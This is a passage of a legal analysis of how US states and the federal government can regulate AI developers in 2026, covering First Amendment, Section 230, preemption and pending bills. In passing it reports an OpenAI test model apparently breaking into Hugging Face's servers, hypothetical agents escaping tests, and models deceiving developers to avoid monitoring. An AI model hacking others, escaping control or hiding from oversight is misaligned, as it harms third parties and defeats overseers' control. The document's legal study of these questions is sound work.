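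Florida would therefore struggle to collect penalties for the way OpenAI trains models in California. California's attorney general says some of OpenAI's testing was illegal, but that gives only California a reason to punish the company. *State Farm* does not settle whether Florida can get an injunction, because an injunction is not a punishment. But in *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Court said a state may not use economic penalties to change a company's lawful conduct in other states, and OpenAI could argue that an order to halt training would have the same effect.

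Uthmeier can answer that he is protecting Floridians from a danger that starts in California. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), the Supreme Court agreed to stop two Tennessee smelters from sending fumes into Georgia that were killing its forests. But those fumes were already crossing the border, while a model in training harms nobody in Florida unless it escapes or OpenAI releases it. Georgia also sued in the US Supreme Court rather than in its own courts.

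Uthmeier would have a better chance with a narrower request. A Florida judge could bar OpenAI from offering new models in Florida until outsiders approved the models' safeguards. That order would resemble California's pork law, and OpenAI might adopt the safeguards everywhere to keep its Florida customers. California avoids this problem because OpenAI is based there.

### Are a chatbot's answers protected speech?

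Under the First Amendment, a state usually cannot restrict speech because of its content unless the law passes strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling reason and restrict no more speech than it needs to. A law that affects speech for reasons unrelated to its content faces an easier test, intermediate scrutiny. It must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

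This defense probably won't defeat the deception claims against OpenAI, because the First Amendment does not protect fraud or misleading advertising. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), fundraisers for a veterans' charity kept 85 cents of every dollar but allegedly told donors that a significant part would go to the charity. The Supreme Court unanimously let Illinois's attorney general sue them for fraud.

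Companies have more protection when they take part in public debate. OpenAI could argue that its pledge to spend more computing power on safety research was a statement about AI policy, not an advertisement. In 2002 the California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from Nike, which had publicly defended conditions in its overseas factories. That ruling helps California, which is suing over OpenAI's assurances about its testing, more than it helps other states, because their courts don't have to follow it.

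Claims about what a chatbot told someone are more vulnerable to a First Amendment defense. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that those words were speech, because she thought the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She let most of the suit continue, including claims that the app was a defective product. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

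*Garcia* helps the states only to a limited extent, because Conway left the main question open and let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. That right does not depend on who or what produced the words. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without deciding whether the foreign senders had any rights. By the same reasoning, a state that banned chatbots from discussing abortion would violate users' rights even if a chatbot has none. On this basis, courts will probably protect much of what chatbots write.

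Attorneys general can reply that they object to how a product works, not to the ideas it expresses. In March 2026 a Minnesota judge accepted this argument in the state's suit over TikTok's allegedly addictive features, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The argument works well for age checks and parental controls, which apply regardless of what the chatbot says, but badly for Uthmeier's objection to ChatGPT's first-person language, because a judge would have to control how ChatGPT words its answers.

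Conversations about suicide are harder to classify. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court heard the case of a man who had urged people he met online to kill themselves. It struck down the state's ban on encouraging suicide but upheld its ban on assisting it, which can include explaining how to do it. If other courts made the same distinction, a state could more easily punish a developer whose chatbot gave a teenager instructions than one whose chatbot agreed that life was hopeless.

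### Safety reports and testing rules

The First Amendment also limits a state's power to make companies speak. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have generally let states require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell, as long as the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. States have a harder time defending laws that require a company to give an opinion.

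In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. In another case that year, it blocked a requirement that online companies assess and report whether their services might expose children to harmful content. A developer could cite both rulings to challenge SB 53's requirements for risk assessments and safety plans.

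California can reply that SB 53 concerns physical danger from a company's own product. A developer's report on the risk of a cyberattack is more like a chemical plant's report on the risk of an explosion than like a social network's opinion about hate speech. Incident reports should be the easiest part of the law to defend, because they mostly state what happened and when.

xAI has already lost an early round over another California disclosure law, which makes developers publish summaries of the data they used to train their models. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that in March a federal judge refused to block the law while xAI's suit continues. He criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about how developers build models. The ruling doesn't finally uphold the law, and xAI could still win with better evidence.

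Rules on testing raise fewer free speech problems. Breaking into another company's servers isn't speech, and neither is connecting a dangerous model to the internet. Courts have often treated computer code as speech but let governments regulate what it does. Minnesota's memorandum cites a 2026 federal appeals court decision that code for making 3D-printed guns was not expressive. A state could probably require sealed computers for cyberattack tests on the same grounds.

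OpenAI would have a better First Amendment argument against a complete halt to training. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, because a special tax on the materials of speech can burden speech. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot needs a trained model to produce answers, just as a newspaper needs ink to print. Florida would then have to show why it needed to stop the training instead of making it safer.

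### Section 230

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a Facebook user posts a threat, people generally cannot sue Facebook for publishing it. But a company has no such protection for information that it is responsible for creating or developing, even in part.

That exception probably covers most of what a chatbot writes. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a housing website could be liable for making users state their sex and sexual orientation and then using the answers to filter listings, because the site had helped develop the allegedly illegal content. OpenAI contributes much more to ChatGPT's answers, since its model generates the words. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of Congress, have also said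 that it does not protect generative AI.

OpenAI could respond that users decide what to ask for and that its models learned from other people's writing. That argument has some force if ChatGPT quotes a website word for word, but much less if it composes a suicide note. It is also hard to reconcile with a claim that ChatGPT's answers are OpenAI's own speech. OpenAI could avoid contradicting itself by relying instead on its users' right to receive the answers.

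Section 230 offers even less protection against many of the states' claims. OpenAI wrote its own advertisements, so it cannot argue that someone else is responsible for misleading ones. Courts have also allowed some suits over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed how fast users were moving. The Ninth Circuit let the case continue because the parents were challenging a feature that Snap had built, not a message that someone had posted.

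Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws, including criminal ones, but does not affect the enforcement of federal criminal law. In 2016, for example, a California judge relied on Section 230 to dismiss pimping charges against the people behind Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for sex. Federal prosecutors charged Backpage executives two years later.

In 2013, forty-seven attorneys general asked Congress to extend the exception to state crimes. In 2018, Congress extended it only to some crimes connected with sex trafficking and prostitution.

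This could matter in Uthmeier's criminal investigation of OpenAI. The company says ChatGPT gave the accused Florida State University gunman information that was available across the internet. If a court decided that the answers were other people's information, Section 230 could block a state charge based on them, but not a federal one. Showing that the facts were available elsewhere would not be enough for OpenAI, though, because a newspaper that reports public facts still writes its own articles.

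### xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on fake nude images

Minnesota's law is the first in the country to ban "nudification" tools. It forbids companies to let people use a website, app or other software to make realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original picture did not. There is an exception for tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill from a human creator, according to *Nudification technology*, a summary for the state House (Davis and Pampuch, 2026). The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each violation, and victims can sue for damages.

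Legislators heard from three women whose trusted friend had made fake sexual images of them and dozens of others. They also heard about a tool that made an estimated 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) identifies the tool as xAI's Grok. Only one legislator voted against the ban.

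xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on July 27, five days before the law took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists the First Amendment as the company's only legal theory. A Commerce Clause claim would have been difficult because xAI can make Grok behave differently in Minnesota. Section 230 would also have been a weak defense, since Grok makes the images itself. X Corp., Musk's social media company, does rely on Section 230 in its separate challenge to Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes, Newsday reported, but that case concerns what users post.

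xAI accepts that Minnesota may try to stop people from spreading fake nudes of someone who has not consented. Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech*, report its objection that the ban also covers images whose subjects agreed to them or made them. The company adds that the law has no exception for developers that try in good faith to prevent such images. Nor does the state have to prove that a developer knew about an image. If users made 100,000 illegal images, xAI told the court, it could owe $50 billion (100,000 × $500,000), according to The Next Web's *xAI says the First Amendment protects the right to build ‘nudify’ tools* (2026).

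The law's definition of an intimate part includes the inner thigh and the breast of any human being. xAI says the law could therefore cover shirtless men, people in swimwear and satire. One of xAI's examples, described in Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*, is an AI image of the politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers.

Minnesota mainly argues in reply that it has banned a feature of a tool, not any kind of speech. It says xAI cannot argue on behalf of users who want to make these images, because the company forbids them to do so and has sued some who did. The state also argues that satire remains legal, because the law covers only images that a reasonable person would believe are real, and that a consenting adult who wants a nude picture can take one with a camera.

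Minnesota also says that laws against sharing such images come too late, because making the image already harms the person in it. xAI says it made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2026, and Minnesota treats that number as proof that existing laws have not solved the problem.

The claim that the law does not regulate speech is hard to accept, because nobody can tell whether an image is illegal without looking at its content. If the judge applies strict scrutiny, the law's lack of an exception for consent could be a serious problem. Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, says Minnesota's Supreme Court had already shown legislators how to draft a law that would survive. In 2020 that court upheld a state ban on sharing private sexual images without the consent of the person in them.

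But xAI wants to block the whole law, so it has to show that the law forbids a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what the state may ban. Much of what the law covers, such as sexual images of real children, has no First Amendment protection. Minnesota points out that xAI gave no figures for how many lawful images the ban would prevent. This is probably the state's best argument for keeping the law, though xAI could still challenge a later penalty over a particular lawful image.

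A narrower Texas law, Levy and Ortutay report, makes the owner of a website or app liable if the owner knew the person shown had not consented, or failed to remove the image promptly after a complaint. This addresses most of xAI's objections but protects victims less. Grok can make an image in seconds without any employee seeing it, so the company often won't know about the image until someone complains.

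On August 18 the US Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the case over Minnesota's nudify ban. Such a statement lets the federal government give its views in a case it has not joined. *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department took no side on whether to block the law, but argued that it goes further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. According to Raw Story, the department gave the example of a fake image of "a shirtless man in a swimming pool," which Minnesota's law would cover and federal law would not.

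The example supports xAI's argument that the definition is too broad. But a state can forbid more than federal law does unless Congress has barred it from doing so. The department also warned states not to harm national and economic security, but a ban on one image-editing feature seems unlikely to do so.

Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's AI nudification law on July 31 and again on September 4, without deciding whether it violated the First Amendment. In the second ruling, he wrote that xAI's delay of nearly three months "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). He also considered that xAI had already changed Grok in Minnesota (eWeek, *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*). The change shows that xAI could comply, but it may also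 mean that Minnesotans lost some lawful uses of the tool.

xAI appealed the same day. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports.

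In February the same court had left Minnesota's election deepfake ban in force because a state legislator waited 16 months to seek an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The judges may have thought that xAI's shorter delay mattered less, or that xAI had a strong free speech claim. The court had apparently not decided the appeal by early December.

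xAI asked for protection only for itself, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order*, so Ellison may still be able to enforce the ban against other companies that offer these tools. Because Ellison is the only defendant, a woman could also try to sue xAI under the same law if someone used Grok to make a fake nude of her, though the company would raise the same First Amendment defense.

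## Can Washington take the subject away from the states?

Congress could displace almost any state law on AI, including California's SB 53, but it had not done so by early December 2026. President Trump has tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order, lawsuits and threats to withhold money. He cannot cancel those laws himself, because only valid federal law can displace a state law, and the power to displace state laws comes mainly from Congress.

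### How federal law displaces state law

Lawyers call this displacement preemption. It is easiest to recognize when Congress writes it into a statute, which is called express preemption. For example, the 1978 law that deregulated the airlines bars states from enforcing their own laws relating to fares, routes and services.

If a statute has no such clause, a court can still find conflict preemption when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when the state law would obstruct what Congress wanted to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver seriously injured in a crash sued Honda because her 1987 car had no airbag. Honda could have installed one without breaking federal law. But federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices, and the Supreme Court held by 5 to 4 that a duty to install airbags would interfere with that plan.

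Field preemption applies when Congress regulates a subject so completely that it leaves no room for state rules. In a 1983 case from California, the Supreme Court said that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. But it let California block new nuclear plants until there was a way to dispose of their waste, because the state's reasons were economic.

AI developers have little basis for arguing field preemption today, because Congress has not created a comparable federal system for AI. They would have a stronger argument if Congress set up an agency to license models and did not address state law. A bill's clause on state law can therefore matter as much as its safety rules.

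### Floors and ceilings

Suppose Congress gave developers 72 hours to report any AI agent's escape from a test, while Ohio gave them 24. A developer that reported an escape after 30 hours would have obeyed the federal law, but whether Ohio could punish it would depend on what Congress wrote about state rules.

| What Congress wrote | Ohio's 24-hour limit | The report after 30 hours |
|---|---|---|
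| A floor: states may require more | Stays in force | Breaks Ohio law, so Ohio's attorney general can sue |
| A ceiling: states may not add to the federal rule or differ from it | Ohio can no longer enforce it | Lawful |
| Nothing about state law | Probably stays in force, because a developer can obey both laws by reporting within 24 hours | Probably breaks Ohio law, though the developer could argue that rushed reports obstruct the federal system |

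Congress could also forbid state rules without writing federal ones, which is roughly what a moratorium does. The developer in this example would then have no deadline.

States might challenge a moratorium under *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. The Court held that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not tell state legislatures what laws to pass. It said the airline law was different because it gave airlines a right to do business free of certain state rules. Congress could defend an AI moratorium as giving developers a similar right, so the states' challenge would probably fail.

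### Would general consumer and criminal laws survive?

Iowa is suing OpenAI under its Consumer Fraud Act, which doesn't mention AI. A federal ban on state AI laws might or might not stop that suit, depending on how the ban is worded.

Attorneys general lost a similar dispute in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992). Several had warned airlines that misleading fare advertisements broke state consumer protection laws. The Supreme Court held that Texas could not enforce its law against the advertisements, because the federal airline statute overrode any state law relating to fares, even one that applied to all businesses.

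Smokers in Maine did better in *Altria v. Good* (2008), where they accused a tobacco company of using the word "light" to mislead people about its cigarettes. Federal law prevented states from imposing advertising rules based on smoking and health. But the Court ruled 5 to 4 that the smokers could use Maine's deceptive practices law, because the duty not to deceive people applies to every business and is not based on smoking and health.

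If Congress banned all state laws "relating to" AI models, OpenAI could use *Morales* against the eight suits that states filed in October. Those suits would be much safer if Congress banned only state rules on how companies develop AI, and safer still if it also expressly exempted consumer protection and other general laws.

California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify. Its nuisance claim is based on general law, but Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to control how OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI could argue that such an order amounts to a state rule on AI development. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), when it held that a federal ban on additional state requirements for medical devices also blocked ordinary negligence suits over a device that federal regulators had approved. A federal ban on state development rules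 could therefore block the new testing rules Bonta wants but still let him seek penalties for false statements.

General criminal laws against fraud, hacking and manslaughter would probably survive a ban on AI-specific rules too. Florida's proposal to punish companies with "practical control" over an AI product would be more likely to be blocked, because it applies specifically to AI.

### The ten-year moratorium

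In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. It exempted laws that treated AI like comparable technology, as well as provisions with criminal penalties. A state could therefore have kept some AI rules by making violations a crime, even though the measure was meant to lighten the burden on companies.

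The moratorium ran into the Senate's Byrd rule, which keeps measures with little to do with the budget out of certain budget bills. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that the Senate Commerce Committee responded by tying the moratorium to federal broadband grants. A state could then have kept its AI laws only by giving up the money.

Forty attorneys general from both parties had already urged Congress to reject the House version. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a five-year version that spared some laws on deceptive practices and children's safety, as long as they did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. This condition could have given OpenAI a new defense in almost every consumer case, because OpenAI could have argued that large penalties or age checks were too burdensome.

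Blackburn withdrew her support, and on July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The vote makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was, because the compromise had already collapsed and even Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it.

### The December 2025 executive order

Trump signed an order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" on December 11, 2025. The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026) says it discourages states from adopting or enforcing AI rules that conflict with federal policy. The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and suggests that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results, according to Colorado Politics' *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order* (2025).

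Fortune (2026) reports that the order directed the US Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state laws, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered a problem. The order also threatened to restrict broadband and other grants to states with AI laws. The White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. Most of the October claims against OpenAI fall into those categories, but SB 53 does not clearly fit them.

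An executive order does not stop a state attorney general from enforcing a state law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum telling state courts to review the convictions of certain Mexican prisoners, after an international court ruled that the United States had violated their treaty rights. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas because neither Congress nor a treaty had given the president the power to set aside the state's rules. Trump has even less to rely on, since no treaty covers SB 53.

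The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since the order and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC is right about the president, but an agency can sometimes override state law by regulation if Congress has given it power over the subject.

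Trump's order asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, and Congress has not put it in charge of AI models. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected the FCC's attempt to stop states from adopting their own net neutrality rules, partly because the agency had said it lacked the authority to impose such rules itself. A state could make much the same objection to an FCC rule on AI.

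**The litigation task force.** In 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, created in November 2026, has taken over that work, though it mainly deals with crimes and other misconduct involving AI. To defeat a state law, the department has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. There is no general federal AI statute, so the department has to rely heavily on constitutional arguments about commerce and speech.

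The federal government can also support a company that is already suing a state. It backed xAI's suit against Colorado, Sequeira reported, and later supported the company's objections to Minnesota's ban on fake nude images. Colorado has since repealed the disputed provision, but businesses had also objected to it, so federal pressure may not have been decisive.

**The funding threat.** Congress can influence state law by attaching conditions to federal money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of some highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. But the president generally cannot add conditions that Congress did not authorize. In 2018, the Ninth Circuit ruled that, without Congress's approval, Trump could not deny grants to cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officials.

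The Commerce Department has some discretion over the roughly $42 billion broadband program, so it might have a better argument than Trump had in the immigration case. It would still need to tie that discretion to AI laws, which have little to do with whether a rural house gets an internet connection. The threat may influence even a state that expects to win in court, because the state could wait years for the money.

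In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. Technology companies and venture capitalists praised the request, while state legislators who had passed AI laws criticized it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

### The FTC's proposal on "accuracy"

The December order also directed the FTC to address state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models," Sequeira reported. On July 1, 2026, the FTC responded with a proposed policy statement. The agency said companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and elsewhere, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

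The FTC reasons that companies market their chatbots as helpful, so consumers expect the most accurate answers available. A company that secretly steers the answers toward another goal would therefore violate Section 5's ban on deception. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that such steering could include training a chatbot to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups.

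If Section 5 really forbade something that a state required, the federal law would prevail. But the FTC objects to "undisclosed ideological objectives," so a chatbot company, for example, could obey both laws by telling users that it adjusts answers to comply with Colorado law.

The theory also fits Colorado's original law badly. The law covered decisions such as hiring, where an AI system often recommends what someone should do. A recommendation to interview one applicant instead of another is not true or false the way a date or a chemical formula is. Changing how the system ranks applicants need not make it less accurate, and could make it more accurate if the old ranking relied on a misleading sign of ability.

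The proposal was still a draft when the public comment period closed on July 31. Even a final policy statement would only explain how the agency reads the law, and judges would not have to agree. The Food and Drug Administration once declared in the introduction to a rule that state lawsuits over drug labels interfered with its work. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave that view no weight and upheld a verdict for a musician who had lost part of her arm after an injection.

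Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant, told Sequeira that the proposal's real effect was "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption." The pressure may still matter, because a developer already under FTC investigation has a reason not to provoke the agency. But the FTC would be acting against the developer, and it could not use the statement to repeal Colorado's law or punish Colorado for passing it.

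Critics also objected on free speech grounds. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth." Keith Fentonmiller adds in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) that the proposal identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer. This matters because, under a deception theory, the FTC would have to show that people understood "helpful" to mean free of undisclosed steering.

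The theory could also help the states the FTC is trying to restrain. Tyler Thompson, a technology lawyer at Reed Smith, told Sequeira that it was "huge news" that adjusting a model could be a deceptive practice. An attorney general could use the same reasoning to argue that OpenAI deceived people by tuning ChatGPT, without telling them, to flatter them and keep them talking. Several states already allege something close to this.

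### How the bills in Congress changed

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

According to the American Action Forum, a conservative policy group, the draft would have blocked state rules on how companies train, evaluate and release frontier models, but not consumer protection or other general laws. DLA Piper's *US Federal* explains that the draft could have displaced the states' frontier developer laws but would have left rules for companion chatbots in place. New York's RAISE Act could thus have lost much of its force, while the suits over ChatGPT's advertising could have continued.

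States would have received federal safety rules in return. Under the draft, large developers would have had to publish and follow safety plans, hire outside auditors, and report incidents to both federal and state regulators, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Developers that disobeyed would have faced penalties and injunctions. A state with no law like SB 53, such as Montana, could have learned of incidents it might otherwise have missed.

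Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft's definition of a reportable incident was broader than California's because it did not require actual harm, but narrower because it left out models that deceive their developers to avoid monitoring. The draft might therefore have covered the loss of control in the Hugging Face break-in even though nobody was hurt. It would not have covered an agent that hid its activity but remained under control.

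In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption. His objection is strongest if the federal regulator is weak, because states could not fill the gap for three years. A narrower preemption clause could have kept the audits and incident reports without that risk.

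On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members of Congress introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology policy group, says it would have taken precedence over *new* state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, while generally letting states regulate how people deploy and use AI. The bill was less drastic than the June draft, but it could have stopped other states from copying SB 53.

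In September, senators were still discussing preemption of state AI laws as part of a bill that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

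### The three proposals in December 2026

By December 4, three major proposals were before Congress, and none would preempt stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

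| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Does a model need approval before release? | No general licensing system | Yes | It must meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
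| Other main features | No binding federal safety standards | A licensing system for advanced models | Possible limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for unintended actions |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would most clearly affect a case like the Hugging Face break-in. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, so a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release could still be covered. MONITOR's approval requirement applies to releases, so it would not by itself stop a company from running a dangerous experiment on an unreleased model.

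SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people or companies. This would let Hugging Face avoid its main problem under the federal hacking law, that nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in. But Hashim and colleagues warn that most of SAFE's measures would not take effect for 18 months. One exception is the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders, which would take effect almost immediately.

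The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three proposals. It could block a dangerous model, but it sets no binding safety standards, so a developer might not know in advance what would make a model unacceptable. A state could set more specific rules, because the revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws.

State attorneys general could keep enforcing stronger state laws under any of the three proposals. They could not normally sue over violations of the federal rules unless Congress expressly let them. Hashim and colleagues describe no such role in any of the bills.

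Courts might still have to decide what counts as a stronger law. If the federal government required a report within 72 hours and California required a more detailed one within 15 days, each rule would be stronger in one respect. A developer with federal approval for a model could also argue, as Honda did in *Geier*, that a state order to withdraw the model interfered with the federal plan. Congress could avoid much of this litigation by stating that federal approval does not protect a company from state law.

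SAFE has one Republican sponsor, Maloy. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says the two of them are still talking. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that the change in control could bring a federal standard without ending the differences among state laws. Trump could veto a bill that left those differences in place, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

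Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Developers may comply to stay on good terms with the administration, but the deadline does not override state audit requirements.

### Could attorneys general enforce a federal AI law?

Congress can set federal rules and also let states enforce them. For example, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 generally requires websites and apps to get a parent's permission before collecting personal information from children under 13. The FTC writes the detailed rules, and both the FTC and state attorneys general can sue companies that break them.

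An attorney general brings the case in federal court on behalf of the state's residents and can seek an injunction, damages or refunds. The state normally has to notify the FTC first and send it the complaint, so that the agency can join the case. While an FTC case is pending, the state cannot file its own case under the act against the same company for the same violation.

New York has used the act both alone and with the FTC. In 2018 it settled with Oath, which owned AOL, for nearly $5 million over targeted advertising on children's websites. The next year, Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million over similar allegations, with $136 million going to the FTC and $34 million to New York.

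Congress could use the same arrangement for AI safety reports. Suppose it required every large developer to report an escaped agent within 72 hours and let attorneys general enforce the deadline. If OpenAI missed it and the Commerce Department did nothing, Arkansas could sue without first passing its own version of SB 53. Under a law modeled on the privacy act, though, Arkansas would have to show that the violation had harmed or threatened its residents, which might be hard if the agent had attacked one company in New York.

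Such a law would give developers one federal rule while reducing the risk that a friendly administration would ignore violations. But if Commerce sued first and pursued the case slowly, the states would have to wait. Commerce might then accept a weak settlement, and the company would argue that the matter was closed. Congress could limit this risk by letting states join the federal case and object to a settlement.

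Attorneys general would also give up some advantages of state court, including local juries. They could keep them by suing separately under state law, if Congress preserved that option. The children's privacy act displaces state laws that are inconsistent with it, but in *Jones v. Google* (2023) the Ninth Circuit held that a state law forbidding the same conduct is not inconsistent. Families could therefore sue Google under state law over data it had allegedly collected from children on YouTube.

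Congress can invite attorneys general to enforce a federal AI law, but it cannot require them to. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not require local sheriffs to run background checks on handgun buyers. An attorney general who opposed the AI law, or had no staff to spare for it, could leave enforcement to federal officials.

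## Who has the staff, money and technical knowledge?

An attorney general with the power to sue an AI developer still needs staff to do the work. The federal government has far more technical experts than any state, and nearly all the classified information. But the FTC, whose powers may be the best suited to AI developers, has fewer than 600 people for all its consumer protection work. States that work together can outnumber the FTC's staff.

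### How big are the offices?

The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* plans for a staff of 1,183, split almost evenly between consumer protection and competition. The consumer protection side has the equivalent of 583 full-time employees and about $213 million a year, which is roughly what ChatGPT was bringing in every three days this spring. Of those employees, 71 work on privacy and identity protection, probably the specialty closest to AI.

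The real numbers are probably lower, because the FTC based its plan on its 2025 budget. Congress gave it $383.6 million for the 2026 fiscal year, about 10 percent less than in 2025, and approved 1,100 full-time positions, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027* (2026). The agency had 1,224 the year before. In June, FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) that expensive lawsuits and the need for more staff justified an increase of nearly $45 million. He mentioned antitrust economists and lawyers, so much of the extra money might not go to AI cases.

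The consumer staff also have a lot of other work. In fiscal 2025 they filed 40 complaints in federal court, on subjects including gym memberships and event tickets.

The Justice Department has thousands of lawyers, but few of them specialize in computers. Its Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section has several dozen lawyers in Washington, who support a few hundred specially trained prosecutors around the country. In 2025 the department closed its Consumer Protection Branch and divided the branch's work between its Criminal and Civil Divisions.

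Some state attorneys general have large staffs, but many of those employees do work unrelated to regulating companies. California's office has more than 5,000 employees, including crime laboratory staff and criminal investigators. Texas's has roughly 4,000, more than half of whom work on child support, and New York's has about 1,800. California has had a privacy unit since 2012, and Texas set up a privacy team in 2024 that Attorney General Ken Paxton expected to become the largest in the country. Vermont has about 650,000 people, and its attorney general's entire office is much smaller than the FTC's consumer protection staff.

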